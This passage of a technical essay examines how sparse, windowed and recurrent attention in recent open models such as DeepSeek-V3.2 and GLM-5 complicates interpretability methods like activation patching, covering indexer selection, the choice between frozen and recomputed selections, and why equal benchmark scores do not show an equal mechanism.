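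The full-attention layers in these models can also differ from textbook attention. Muse Glimmer rotates queries and keys by position only in its window layers. In its full-attention layers, the attention score depends on the vectors at the two positions, so distance affects it only if earlier layers have added positional information to those vectors. An induction head in one of these layers would need that information to attend most strongly to the most recent match.

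Most Gemma 4 models reuse each key as the value in their full-attention layers, as V4 does. Google reports that this cuts those layers' cache by 37.5%. That figure would make sense if the model stores each shared vector once, plus a rotated copy of the quarter of the key that encodes position, for a total of 1.25 vectors per token instead of two.

P1 is true of these window hybrids, but researchers can deal with it fairly easily. A window is a fixed mask that doesn't depend on the text, and the plain attention code in standard tools can apply it. Researchers who run Gemma 4 as configured should get the same windows as its users. The risk is in assuming, without repeating the study, that findings from an older full-attention model hold in Gemma 4.

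Recurrent layers are a bigger departure because they store no keys or values for individual tokens. Each head keeps a matrix $M$ of fixed size and updates it at every token. Tan and colleagues describe the rule in Mamba-2, which NVIDIA uses in Nemotron Nano 2. In slightly different notation, the update is

$$M_t = a_t M_{t-1} + w_t u_t^\top$$

Here $u_t$ is the content to be stored, $w_t$ is the direction in which the head writes it, and the number $a_t$ sets how much of the old matrix survives. To produce its output, the head reads the matrix along another direction, $c_t$, which gives $M_t^\top c_t$. Starting from an empty matrix, an earlier token $i$ contributes

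$$(c_t \cdot w_i)\,\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{t} a_j\Big)\,u_i$$

to the output at position $t$. The dot product $c_t \cdot w_i$ works much like the match between a query and a key, but there is no softmax, so tokens don't compete for a fixed total weight. Instead, older content fades. If every $a_j$ is 0.99, "Sally" keeps 0.01% of its strength after 900 tokens. If every $a_j$ is 0.9999, it keeps 91%. The layer computes $a_j$ from the text, so a model could learn to preserve a name through a long stretch of unimportant words. Qwen's recurrent layers use a variant called Gated DeltaNet, which can also revise what the matrix already holds.

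A researcher could calculate these contributions for every pair of tokens and draw them like an attention pattern. But the matrix mixes all the tokens together, so there is no separate cached entry for "Sally" to evict, skip or patch. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.8-27B work this way. All eleven models in Tan and colleagues' comparison keep some way of looking up stored entries, and none relies on recurrent layers alone.

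### Why some developers keep full attention

Wei and colleagues at Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, write that they believe full attention remains important for quality. The strongest model in their evaluations used full attention in every layer. When they built an 80-billion-parameter hybrid with 128-token windows, they kept full attention in nine of its 49 layers because accuracy dropped significantly with fewer.

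Wei and colleagues' two selective designs needed only five full-attention layers. The exact attention scores from these layers determine what the sparse layers read, so the models need no separately trained indexer. Wei and colleagues suggest that an indexer and sparse attention could later replace even these full-attention layers.

With an 8-bit cache, a million tokens take 12.09 GB in the window hybrid and 2.69 GB in HySparse2, which selects single tokens. On RULER-v2, a set of retrieval and question-answering tasks, the window hybrid scored 35.74 at 256,000 tokens and HySparse2 scored 58.45. An earlier version that selected blocks of 64 tokens scored 32.61, below the window hybrid, so a model that can select from the whole text doesn't automatically beat one that mostly uses windows.

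HySparse2 differs from that earlier version in several ways, but a separate test changed only the size of the selected units. On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, selecting single tokens instead of larger units raised the RULER-v2 score from 49.56 to 56.13 with the same budget of 1,024 tokens.

The developer ran these tests on its own designs, and all three models were trained on relatively little data, about 600 billion tokens. The results support keeping a few full-attention layers, but they don't show whether using full attention in every layer, as K2-Horizon does, is worth the extra compute and memory.

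### What a serving provider can change

A model's architecture fixes which layers select, merge or use a window, but the provider running the model still chooses other settings, such as numerical precision. The commands that vLLM's developers published for serving V4 include an option that stores the attention cache in 8 bits and another that stores the indexer's keys in 4 bits. At 16 bits, V4-Pro's cache for a million tokens takes 9.62 GiB, and using both options roughly halves that.

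For both V3.2 and V4, vLLM's attention code reads a 16-bit cache during prefill and a partly 8-bit one during decoding. The model therefore processes a prompt and its own answer with slightly different arithmetic, even if the provider changes nothing.

A small rounding error in a main-attention key slightly changes that token's weight, whereas one in an indexer key usually has no effect unless the entry is close to the cut-off, where the error can add it to the selection or remove it. If the indexer selects 512 entries, the highest-ranked should be safe, but the 510th may not be, and a head that spreads its attention widely could lose many entries near the cut-off.

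Providers also have a reason to change the indexer, because it becomes the slowest part of attention on long texts. In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, Meituan's engineers timed DeepSeek's design during decoding. The indexer took 26% of each layer's attention time at 4,000 tokens, 61% at 128,000 and 90% at about a million. The sparse attention itself took about 0.1 milliseconds at every length.

LongCat's developers offer a filter that reduces this work without any training. It divides the text into pages, scores one summary per page, and then runs the indexer only on tokens in the highest-scoring pages. With about a million tokens, pages of 64 tokens and the best 512 pages, for example, each query would need about 49,000 comparisons instead of 1,049,000. However, the filter excludes every token on a page whose summary scores too low, even one the indexer would have ranked first. LongCat's developers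 report only marginal losses of quality.

A provider of V3.2 or GLM-5 could make a more drastic change with the method in *Multi-layer Indexer*, which researchers at the company Writer built into SGLang. Each layer attends to the tokens that the previous layer's indexer picked, so its own indexer can run at the same time as its attention. The method needs no new weights, and it made V3.2 generate text 25% faster for single requests at 128,000 tokens.

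The tokens that heads read change a lot from one layer to the next. To measure the overlap between consecutive layers' selections, Writer's researchers divided the number of tokens in both by the number in either, and got about 0.42 for V3.2 and 0.26 for GLM-5. If each layer selects 2,048 tokens, consecutive layers share about 1,210 in V3.2 and about 850 in GLM-5. A GLM-5 layer that used an adjacent layer's selection would miss more than half of the tokens its own indexer would have chosen. Yet scores on several long-text benchmarks stayed within a few points of those with ordinary index sharing, which GLM-5.2 already uses.

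A researcher who wants to reproduce a deployed model's computation needs the serving engine's version and settings as well as the model's name. The evidence above doesn't show that any commercial provider runs Writer's method.

### Objections to adding sparsity after training

Developers of trained sparse attention have a commercial and scientific interest in arguing that post-hoc methods don't work well. Yuan and colleagues make the most detailed case against these methods, raising two engineering objections in addition to the claim about retrieval heads.

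Many post-hoc methods reduce computation in only one phase. H2O reduces attention during decoding but needs heavy computation during prefill, while MInference speeds up prefill but not decoding. This limitation matters most when the unimproved phase accounts for most of the computation. Wei and colleagues describe agents as such a case, because a short command to a tool can return a long document that the model then has to process. A method that speeds up only decoding helps agents little, but it would help much more with a short mathematics problem that takes thousands of tokens of reasoning.

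The other objection is that selecting pages separately for each query head, as Quest does, saves less under grouped-query attention, because the hardware has to load every page that any head in the group selects. Suppose each head selects a sixteenth of the pages, independently of the others. A group of four then loads 23% of the cache, and a group of 16, as in Muse Glimmer, loads 64%. Real heads' selections overlap more, but the saving still shrinks as groups get larger, and models have moved towards larger groups.

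A post-hoc method could avoid this problem by choosing one set of pages for the whole group, as Yuan and colleagues do in NSA, but a head that relies on different pages from the rest of the group might then lose them. The LongCat filter and Writer's method show that training-free changes can bring real speedups, although both modify models that were already sparse.

Yuan and colleagues warned in early 2025 that selecting tokens individually scatters memory access and uses the hardware inefficiently. Meituan's measurements support this, since loading 2,048 scattered tokens used only about 4.5% of its chips' available memory bandwidth. DeepSeek nevertheless chose single-token selection for V3.2, and several other companies have adopted its design.

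These objections are therefore weak evidence that providers avoid post-hoc eviction. Direct evidence that they use it would be a provider's own documentation or measurements of a live service, but the results for H2O, SnapKV and their successors come from researchers' experiments. vLLM's published commands for V4 lower the precision of the cache but include no option to delete tokens according to the attention they have received.

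Serving engines discard old cache entries in window layers, but the model never reads those entries again, so its output doesn't change. Deleting entries that a full-attention layer could still use can change the output, and a provider could do this without changing the published weights or telling its users. P1 remains unproven for this kind of post-hoc eviction, and an argument about deployed models shouldn't depend on it.

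### Closed models

Tan and colleagues' inventory of publicly documented architectures covers 14 families but doesn't include Claude, GPT or Gemini. Their absence alone doesn't prove that their developers have published nothing, since the inventory also omits gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. Those models alternate layers of full attention with layers of attention limited to a 128-token window.

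Google and OpenAI have each disclosed the attention in an open model, and both models use windows. This does not show that Gemini and GPT do the same, because even models from one family, released in the same month, can differ. In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which combines recurrent layers with full attention, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which combines them with selection. GLM-5.3 selects tokens in every layer, while GLM-5.3-Flash, from the same month, is mostly recurrent.

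Anthropic has published work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a short prompt about Aunt Sally. Outsiders can't use it to determine which tokens an attention head in a current Claude model is allowed to read after 200,000 tokens.

Neither the length of a system's context window nor the speed of its answers is enough to identify which attention it runs. DeepSeek-V4 and LongCat-2.0 both accept a million tokens, but one merges tokens and the other keeps them separate. A scheduling change sped up DeepSeek-V3.2 by 25% with the same weights and hardware. Prices are even less informative because they also depend on discounts, competition and how many requests a company can process together.

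Outsiders therefore cannot determine whether P1 holds for closed models. Developers could settle most of the question without releasing weights by stating whether each layer uses full attention, a window, selection, merging or a recurrent state, and at what text length anything is first left out.

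## Tracing causes when a selector decides what attention reads

In the open models that select tokens, P1 holds on long texts, so the argument depends on P3, whether selection affects the quantities that interpretability findings describe. The error formula for eviction doesn't help with V3.2, because that model learned to work with the selected tokens. Tracing what caused an output is difficult when a separate network, the indexer, determines which tokens the heads can read.

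### The indexer as part of the circuit

According to *Multi-layer Indexer*, the selection is the only link between the indexer and attention in a layer. The indexer writes nothing to the residual stream. It ranks the earlier tokens, the top 2,048 form a set $S_t$, and each head computes

$$o_t = \sum_{s \in S_t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

with softmax running over $S_t$ alone. A token outside the set contributes exactly zero to every head in that layer, even if one head's query and key would have given it the highest score in the text. Its content can still arrive indirectly, through a layer whose indexer did select it or through a later token that had already read it.

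At long range, an induction head in V3.2 therefore depends on two matches. The head's query at the second "Aunt" has to match its key at "Sally", and the indexer's query has to match a separate key at "Sally", which comes from a different projection. Both keys have to encode that the previous token was "Aunt". If a researcher ablates the previous-token head in a 100,000-token prompt and the model stops saying "Sally", the induction head may have lost its match, or the indexer may have dropped the earlier "Sally", which can't happen in a 500-token prompt.

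P3 is therefore true by construction for one class of findings. A claim that a head attends to a distant token is also a claim that the indexer in its layer selected that token. How often the indexer's selection changes the result is an empirical question that the usual tools are poorly suited to answer.

### What attention patterns, gradients and graphs leave out

In a selecting layer, the attention pattern is zero wherever the indexer left a token out. Softmax never gives exactly zero, but many of its weights are so small that they look the same as those zeros on a plot. A researcher therefore has to save the selection along with the weights, which serving software may not make easy. *LongCat Sparse Attention* needed a second, slower implementation to draw its attention maps, because the fast one never produces an explicit selection mask.

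Attribution patching fails in a different way. It approximates activation patching with less compute by multiplying the gradient at a vector by the change a patch would make to that vector. But, as in NSA, gradients can't pass through the selection step. A small change in an indexer score usually doesn't affect the output, and when the change causes one selected token to be replaced by another, the output jumps. Attribution patching would therefore give the indexer an estimated effect of zero.

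A token's margin is its indexer score minus the score at rank 2,048, and it shows roughly how far the score could fall before the token dropped out of the selection. This is more useful than the gradient of the indexer's training loss, which contains no information about whether selecting the token helps the model predict the next word.

Attribution graphs with fixed attention patterns already leave out why a head attended to a particular token. In V3.2, they would also leave out why the indexer made that token available to the head. If the indexer drops "Sally", the graph has no edge from "Sally" in that layer and no node that explains why the edge is missing.

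Kamath and colleagues' method for attention scores could probably be extended to the indexer. If a researcher fixes the indexer's head weights, normalisation and set of active ReLUs at their values from one run, an indexer score also becomes a sum over pairs of features. This would show which features gave "Sally" a high score.

The selection would be simpler to explain in one respect than an attention weight, which depends on all the competing scores. As *StreamIndex* (2026) points out, once the query is fixed, an indexer score depends on a single key, with no normalisation across keys. Whether the selector keeps "Sally" depends only on that token's score and the cut-off.

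Sparsity can also make tracing easier. For one prompt, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for the original GPT-2's answer but only 9 to account for their sparse version's. They trained that version to be easy to interpret, though, and its gates had no fixed token budget, which would have required removing one token to admit another.

### A patch that moves one token across the cut-off

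Suppose a long text is about Aunt Mary, and a researcher wants to know whether the vector at "Mary" determines the model's answer. At the input of one layer, she replaces it with the vector at "Sally" from a matching text. For the last query in that layer, the indexer had scored "Mary" at 5.00 (rank 2,049) and "garden" at 5.01 (rank 2,048). The inserted vector scores 5.02, so the name moves up to rank 2,048 and "garden" drops out of the selection. No other token's score changes, since the query is the same and the keys don't interact.

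To see what happens to one head, let its output be a single number that is positive if it favours the answer "Sally" and negative if it favours "Mary". After exponentiation, the 2,047 tokens that stay selected have scores adding up to 95 and values that average out to zero. "Garden" has 1 and a value of 10. The name has 4, with a value of −10 for "Mary" and 10 for "Sally". The head's output depends both on the vector at the name and on which token has the last place:

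| Vector at the name | "Garden" selected | Name selected |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| "Sally" | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If the model recomputes its selection after the patch, the output moves from the top left of the table to the bottom right, an effect of 0.30. If the researcher freezes the selection from the original run, the head can't read the patched token, so the effect is zero. If she freezes the selection from the patched run and uses it for both vectors, the effect is 0.80. All three are correct measurements of the same patch in the same head.

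The recomputed effect of 0.30 combines a change of content with a change of access, and the share assigned to each depends on which is changed first. Changing the content first gives zero for content and 0.30 for access. Changing the access first gives −0.50 for access, because the head can now read "Mary", and 0.80 for content.

Losing "garden" also affects the result. If the layer could select 2,049 tokens, the head could read both "garden" and "Sally" and would output 0.50, so losing "garden" accounts for −0.10. In V3.2, all 128 heads in the layer lose "garden" at once. Some of those heads may not process names, but a patch on a name would still change their output.

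### Frozen or recomputed selection

Patching a vector and recomputing the selection shows what the model would do if that vector were different. This is the right experiment for predicting how a deployed system would behave, because its indexers would also respond to the change. Later layers make a new selection for every position whose query or keys have changed, so a single patch can change what attention reads in many places.

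Frozen selection measures only how much information travels from the patched position through attention connections that were already available. It resembles the pattern-preserving ablation in which Olsson and colleagues held later attention patterns fixed, but it is less restrictive because heads can still shift their weights among the selected tokens. Fixing the weights as well would isolate what the heads copy.

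A researcher who freezes the selection also has to say which run it came from, since in the example one choice gives zero and the other 0.80. The reverse experiment keeps every vector as it was and imposes only the selection from the other run, which measures the effect of access alone. In the example, that would change the head's output by −0.50.

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to compare frozen and recomputed selection in a model with a trained selector. One practical reason may be the amount of data to store. V3.2 selects 2,048 positions per query in each of 61 layers. At four bytes per position, the selections take up 488 KiB per token, or 61 GiB for a prompt of 131,072 tokens.

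Saving one selection for a group of neighbouring tokens would be too crude. *ADIndex* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined the selections of 16 consecutive queries on texts of about 128,000 tokens. The combined set would contain 2,048 tokens if all 16 queries selected the same ones, and 32,768 if there were no overlap. The largest combined set had 4,486 tokens in one layer and 22,688 in another. A researcher can store far less by freezing selections only at the positions that matter, such as the question and the answer, as long as she recomputes the selections at other positions and reports that she did.

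Ablations involve a similar choice. If a researcher hides a token before the indexer ranks the text, the token at rank 2,049 takes the free place, and the ablation measures how the model performs without the hidden token. Hiding it after the ranking leaves the place empty, so the ablation measures what the token contributed alongside the other selected tokens.

### Does the indexer find the relevant tokens?

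The most detailed published look at a trained indexer's choices is a case study by LongCat's developers. They gave the model 78 lines in the same format, each pairing a long random key with a long random value, and asked for the value of one key. The prompt had about 6,000 tokens, of which each query could read the first 16, the latest 1,024, and about 1,000 more that the indexer selected.

In layer 26, averaged over the tokens of the question, the indexer selected 58% of the tokens in the relevant line, compared with 22% for the average line. Random selection would give about 20%, or roughly 1,000 of the 5,000 tokens outside the recent window. Within the relevant line, the indexer selected the key, the value and the "is:" between them more often than the other tokens.

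The developers also compared the selected tokens with the 2,048 that would have received the most attention under full attention. On average, the two sets shared 56 to 66% of their tokens, depending on the layer, but the selected tokens accounted for 95 to 98% of the attention. Most of the tokens on which the sets differed therefore received little attention from the average head.

The average can hide a large loss in one specialised head. An average loss of 5% across a layer's 32 heads adds up to 1.6 heads' worth of attention, so one head could lose everything it would have attended to while the others lost almost nothing. The case study also uses a single prompt, short enough for a third of it to fit within the budget. It reports what the indexer selected but doesn't alter the selection, so it can't establish that the selection caused the right answer.

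### Forcing a different selection

*Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* does change the selection. It uses four ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters and a method that skips blocks of tokens with low attention scores. For each question, the experimenters recorded which blocks the model read, then reran it on the same prompt with two selections they imposed, one containing the evidence for the right answer and the other containing evidence for a wrong one.

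They did this for two tasks, looking up stored values and checking scientific claims, at two levels of sparsity. This gave 16 combinations of model, task and level, with 58 to 100 questions each. In 13, forcing in the wrong evidence rather than the right evidence moved the model significantly towards the wrong answer. The other three showed no clear effect. The significant shifts ranged from 0.02 to 2.08 logits, the units of the model's scores before softmax. A shift of 2.08 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by eight.

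The study's control is its most useful feature for interpretability. When the experimenters imposed the selection the model had made on its own, no answers changed. Any patching experiment that freezes the selection needs the same check, because otherwise the code that imposes the selection could be causing the effect.

A second experiment compared sparse with full attention, using short inserted passages that differed in a single token. In Qwen3-8B on the lookup task, sparsity weakened the passage's influence by 0.31 logits when a quarter of the blocks were missing and strengthened it by 0.93 when three quarters were. On scientific claims, sparsity strengthened the influence in the same model by 0.19 logits with a quarter missing and weakened it by 0.08 with three quarters missing. In Llama-3.1-8B, sparsity weakened the influence in both tasks, but by less as sparsity increased. A selector's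 effect on one passage therefore can't be predicted from the sparsity level alone.

The study presents a third experiment as direct evidence that sparsity harms a passage by cutting its links to other blocks. Isolating the inserted block reduced its influence from 4.48 logits to exactly zero in all 1,536 cases. This uniform result suggests that the intervention closed every route from the block to the answer, which would make any other result impossible. The experiment provides little evidence about a selector that closes only some of the routes.

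All four models were trained with full attention, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to V3.2 or GLM-5, which have adapted to their indexers. But the experimental design would carry over directly, since a researcher could force the relevant tokens into V3.2's selection, or keep them out, and leave the rest of the computation alone.

### Interventions on DeepSeek-V4-Flash

V4-Flash's indexer picks 512 merged entries per query. Outside researchers have altered it more than any other trained selector, mainly to save memory or computation.

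*Self-Indexing Attention for Compression-Compatible Sparse Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) replaced each 8-bit number in the indexer's stored keys with its sign, which takes one bit. In a stress test, the cache could then hold 34% more tokens. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts each, the altered model gave 228 correct answers out of 480 and the original gave 234. Sampling alone could easily produce a difference of six. The score doesn't measure how many of the 512 entries changed, and accuracy on problems with short statements and long reasoning is not very sensitive to such changes, as the results for random eviction showed.

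*AttentionIndex* speeds up the search by scoring only part of the text, then measures how many of the original indexer's choices it recovers. With 24,576 candidates on a collection of long-document questions, it recovered 90.66% for V4-Flash and 89.70% for GLM-5.3, missing about 48 of V4-Flash's 512 entries and 211 of GLM-5.3's 2,048 tokens. An older method tested for comparison missed 24% and 33%. If a provider adopted such a search, a patching result that depended on one entry near the cut-off might not hold on its servers.

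In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, software hides everything outside the part of the text that the model selects before the indexer ranks the entries, so all 512 places go to that part. V4-Flash became 3.1 points more accurate, but it also took 2.78 times as many generation steps. The extra reasoning is a more likely cause of the gain than the hiding. When the researchers separated the effects of the instructions and the hiding in Gemma and Qwen models, the instructions alone left accuracy about the same or slightly higher, and the hiding lowered it by about 2 points.

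Researchers could borrow another test from *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its developers had added their own memory indexer to V4-Flash, which then did badly on a task with many similar passages. They recorded how much attention each block received over an entire answer, then reran the model with only the top 50, 25 or 10% of blocks. This helps show whether the budget was too small or the selector picked badly, and they attributed the failure to their selector. No deployed system could select blocks this way, because it would need to know future attention.

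The same separation would help explain the failures that Zhu and colleagues found in V4, where accuracy depended on how a passage lined up with the groups of merged tokens. At a bad alignment, the indexer might fail to select the right entry out of about 32,000, or it might select an entry that doesn't contain enough of the passage. Forcing the right entry into the selection would distinguish the two, because accuracy would recover only if the indexer had failed to select it.

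### Twenty-one selections for 78 layers

Each layer of V3.2 has its own indexer, so the indexers can be ablated one layer at a time. In GLM-5.2, layers share selections. *LongStraw* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training GLM-5.2 on very long texts, lists 78 attention layers, of which 21 compute a selection and 57 reuse one, so each selection serves 3.7 layers on average.

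Suppose layer 20 computes a selection and layers 21 to 23 reuse it. The claim "Layer 22 selects 'Sally'" is then about the indexer in layer 20. A patch at the input of layer 20 can change which tokens all four layers read. Layers 22 and 23 still read the same tokens after a patch at the input of layer 22, so freezing the selection gives the same result as recomputing it until the next layer with an indexer, where the two can differ.

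Sharing also restricts where a circuit can form. The indexer in layer 20 uses vectors that layer 20's attention hasn't yet updated. If a previous-token head in layer 20 writes "comes after Aunt" into the vector at "Sally", an induction head in layer 21 can use that information in its key, but it inherits a selection that the indexer made before the information was there. This pair of heads would work normally on a short text, but on a long one it works only if something else led the indexer to select "Sally".

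Training can lessen this. Bai and colleagues proposed teaching a shared indexer to predict the average attention of all the layers it serves, which makes it less likely to keep a token that only one of those layers needs. With 64 heads per layer, a perfect indexer serving one layer is guaranteed to keep any token that receives at least 3.1% of a head's attention. Averaging over four layers would raise that threshold to 12.5%.

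Their training-free method also serves as a rough ablation study of indexers. In a model with 47 layers, they removed indexers one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal harmed next-token prediction least. The first 20 removals did little damage, but the damage rose clearly after about 35. The most sensitive layers were mainly early ones and those at transitions in the network, and the removal order was stable across different texts. So some indexers matter much more than others, although a change in average loss doesn't show which heads were affected.

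In part of the network described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the first layer with a full search builds a pool of candidate tokens for each query, and later indexers may choose only from that pool during generation. If that layer leaves a token out, an indexer many layers later can't select it, however well it would have scored. When a late head fails to read a token, the cause may therefore be in a much earlier layer.

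### When the same prompt gives two selections

Even when nobody patches anything, the same weights and prompt can produce slightly different selections from one run to the next. Indexers often compute with 8-bit numbers, so two tokens near the cut-off at rank 2,048 can have the same score or scores that differ only by rounding. A top-k operation doesn't define which of two tied tokens to keep, and software that sorts in parallel may return either.

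Reinforcement learning is especially exposed to this, because it usually generates text with one program and trains with another. In the GLM-5.2 run that Zhou and colleagues describe, vLLM wrote two answers to a mathematics problem, and a second program, Megatron, then computed the training update. Each has to make its own selection. The update relies on the ratio

$$\rho = \exp\big(\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\big)$$

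which compares the probability of a token $y$ under the current weights with its probability under the old ones. If the weights haven't changed, the ratio should be 1. But if the two computations read different tokens and the log-probability comes out 0.25 lower, the ratio is 0.78. Training would treat a difference in the selection as a change in the model.

Zhou and colleagues compute both probabilities in the training program, which keeps differences between the two programs out of the ratio. This doesn't help if the training program makes different selections on two passes over the same text, and vLLM still generated the answers using its own selections. Their run, with two answers and a single update, shows that the procedure works from start to finish on two million tokens, but it is far too short to show whether small differences in selection would destabilise training.

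A fixed rule for ties, such as keeping the earlier token, would make one program consistent with itself. Making two programs agree would require recording the selection during generation and applying it during training, which is the same as frozen selection. Recording GLM-5.2's 21 selections takes 168 KiB per token, or 1.6 GiB for a 10,000-token answer.

The easiest precaution in a patching study is to run the unpatched prompt several times and see how much the selection and the output vary. If the answer's log-probability moves by 0.05 between identical runs, a change of 0.04 after patching does not show that the patch had an effect.

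## Whether equal benchmark scores show an equal mechanism

According to P4, agreement in behaviour does not establish agreement in mechanism. Benchmark scores that barely move therefore can't confirm that findings made with full attention still hold for DeepSeek-V3.2, which skips most of a long text. Someone could argue that the findings hold because heads put nearly all their weight on a few tokens, and a good selector keeps those tokens. On this view, each head writes almost the same vector as under full attention, so the later computation stays the same too.

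### How little of the text a model needs

The argument starts from evidence that attention concentrates on relatively few tokens. Liao and colleagues examined the last 16 queries in a model with its full cache and found that, in most layers, nearly all earlier tokens received minimal attention. Yang and Li counted the attention weights that exceeded a tenth of a head's largest weight, in five models and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. This count grew more slowly than the text in at least 96% of the heads they could follow across text lengths.

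Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, tested how far 20 models can exploit this. The models processed the prompt with full attention, but each generated token could attend only to the earlier tokens with the highest attention weights. Their main method computes every attention score before discarding most of them, so it saves little computation, but an indexer's mistakes in choosing tokens can't affect the results.

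On hard 32,000-token retrieval tasks from RULER, Qwen2.5-72B stayed within 3 points of its full-attention score when it attended to a fiftieth of the text. Qwen3.5-27B, which also has recurrent layers, matched its full-attention score with 16 to 32 selected tokens plus the first 64, which it could always attend to. It also maintained its performance on competition mathematics, where answers averaged about 25,000 tokens, so errors didn't visibly build up.

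As a programming agent, Qwen3.5-27B solved 45 of 58 tasks with full attention, 46 when it read a fifth of the text and 44 when it read a fiftieth. Those 58 are only the tasks on which all three versions submitted a patch that the tests could score. If the 12 tasks on which at least one version ran out of turns are included, the scores are 50, 47 and 47 out of 70. The sparse versions got stuck repeating commands slightly more often, a failure that the smaller set excludes.

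Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAttention*, report the closest match at a small budget. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on hard RULER tasks with 32,000 tokens, and each sparse method read 3% of the cache:

| Method | Treatment of unread tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | (none unread) | 87.04 |
| OpenAttention | Replaced by averages | 86.59 |
| HashAttention | Ignored | 63.48 |
| vAttention | Represented by a random sample | 57.15 |

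At 96,000 tokens, OpenAttention scored 78.10 and full attention 78.01.

OpenAttention still uses the other 97% of tokens, so it does not show that a model can ignore them. It sorts these tokens into clusters, and the query attends to one average entry per cluster. The method adds $\log n$ to the score of an entry that stands for $n$ tokens, so the entry counts as much as $n$ tokens with that score. If "Sally" scores 4 and a thousand other tokens score 1, full attention gives "Sally" 2% of the weight. Dropping the thousand tokens raises that to 100%, while replacing them with one entry adjusted in this way keeps it at 2%.

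A more accurate selector explains part of the gap between the methods. At a 5% budget, replacing vAttention's random sample with averages raised the score from 67.35 to 77.91, and improving the selector then raised it to 86.73. So the score depended both on finding the important tokens and on keeping a summary of the rest.

### Where sparse reading fails

Yang and Li separate four claims that people make when they call attention sparse, none of which implies the next: few weights are large, a few tokens hold most of the weight, dropping the other tokens barely changes the head's output, and dropping them barely changes task performance.

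H2O's count of small weights doesn't show how many tokens hold most of the attention weight, and it can be more misleading for longer texts. An attention map would look sparse in both of the following cases. If a head gives the token of rank $j$ a weight proportional to $1/j^2$, six tokens hold 90% of the weight, however long the text is. If the weight is proportional to $1/\sqrt{j}$, only about a hundred tokens exceed a tenth of the largest weight, however long the text is, but 90% of the weight is spread over 81% of the tokens.

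The effect of skipping tokens also depends on the task. In a controlled model by Yang and Li, keeping only the top tokens helped when one distinctive token held the answer, because it removed noise, and hurt when the answer was an average over the whole text. The quantity that distinguished these cases did not predict which method would do better on real tasks, so the result shows only that the effect can reverse.

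Their benchmark results for Llama-3.1-8B give a stronger reason not to rely on equal scores. With half the cache, StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first and latest tokens, scored 27.04% on LongBench-v2, against 26.84% for the full cache, but it averaged 46.4% on RULER, against 81.6%. LongBench-v2 questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the model was barely doing that task with either cache.

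Small models also lose more than large ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 60 to 38 on RULER's hard tasks when Joshi and colleagues limited its attention to 2% of the tokens. They attribute the drop to how those tokens were chosen, since vAttention restored almost all of the model's full score. vAttention came last in the table above, probably because Yu, Lee and colleagues paired it with HashAttention's less accurate search.

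### DeepSeek's comparison

The most relevant evidence of equal scores comes from a model that companies serve. DeepSeek says it aligned the training configurations of V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp to measure the effect of sparse attention. On 14 benchmarks, V3.2-Exp scored higher than V3.1-Terminus on seven, lower on six and the same on one. On the 13 that use percentages, it scored 0.1 points lower on average. Its largest gain was 2.9 points, on a test of web research in Chinese, and its largest loss was 2.5 points, on a mathematics competition.

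Other tests gave similar results. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, people who compared answers on Chatbot Arena rated the two models about equally in November 2025, and V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent long-text test. Many of the 14 benchmarks have short questions, but reasoning answers often run well past 2,048 tokens, so the indexer must have excluded tokens in many of these tests.

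The benchmark scores are good evidence that users lost little when DeepSeek switched to sparse attention. They are weaker evidence that the mechanism stayed the same, partly because they are totals. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly could disagree on as many as 40 of them.

Averages can also hide internal effects. *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* measured how sparsity changes the influence of an inserted passage. Its three pooled tests for a change in the same direction across models and tasks found no significant effect (all p-values above 0.5). Individual combinations of model and task showed clear effects, but in opposite directions, so they cancelled when pooled.

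### One output, two computations

Even identical answers to every question would not show that two models share a mechanism. Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Training Transformers for KV Cache Compressibility*, prove that for almost any function, two transformers with the same architecture can both compute it but differ in how far their caches can be compressed. One stays accurate when a single entry replaces the cache for an entire prefix, while the other makes errors if it loses even one entry.

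One example is a model that reports the share of each letter in a text. For "aab" followed by "a", the right answer is 3/4 and 1/4. The simplest transformer attends equally to all four tokens and averages them. If someone replaces the three cache entries for "aab" with their average, this transformer averages that one entry with the last "a" and gets 5/6 and 1/6. Another transformer uses positional information to correct for an entry that stands for several tokens. With a full cache, the two transformers give the same answer to any desired precision, so we can distinguish them only by intervening on the cache.

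Gelberg and colleagues also trained real models to tolerate compression by hiding part of the cache during further training. Without compression, the average score on six question-answering benchmarks went from 51.5% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 60.6% to 60.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With compression, the retrained models outperformed the originals by up to 68% on retrieval. The benchmark averages barely reflected the change in the models' internal representations.

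The same ambiguity exists inside a single head. A head that attends to 32,768 tokens can vary 32,767 weights independently, but if its value vectors have length 128, it outputs only 128 numbers before its output matrix. Joshi and colleagues prove that different attention patterns can therefore produce exactly the same output, and use this to argue that attention over a long text can't be truly dense. Carathéodory's theorem also implies that some weighted average of at most 129 of the value vectors exactly equals the full-attention output. Those tokens need not be the ones the head attended to most, so no selector that ranks tokens by attention score would reliably find them.

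Sometimes a better score is a sign of a different computation. *LycheeDecode* (2026) gives some heads full attention and restricts the rest. On one reasoning prompt padded with irrelevant text, the full-attention heads spread weight over words such as "West" and "the", while the restricted heads did not. The paper offers this as the reason its sparse model can beat full attention. If that explanation is right, the sparse model scores higher because its heads attend to different tokens. However, the plot compares two different groups of heads, which may have behaved differently before the restriction.

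### The same loss with fewer heads

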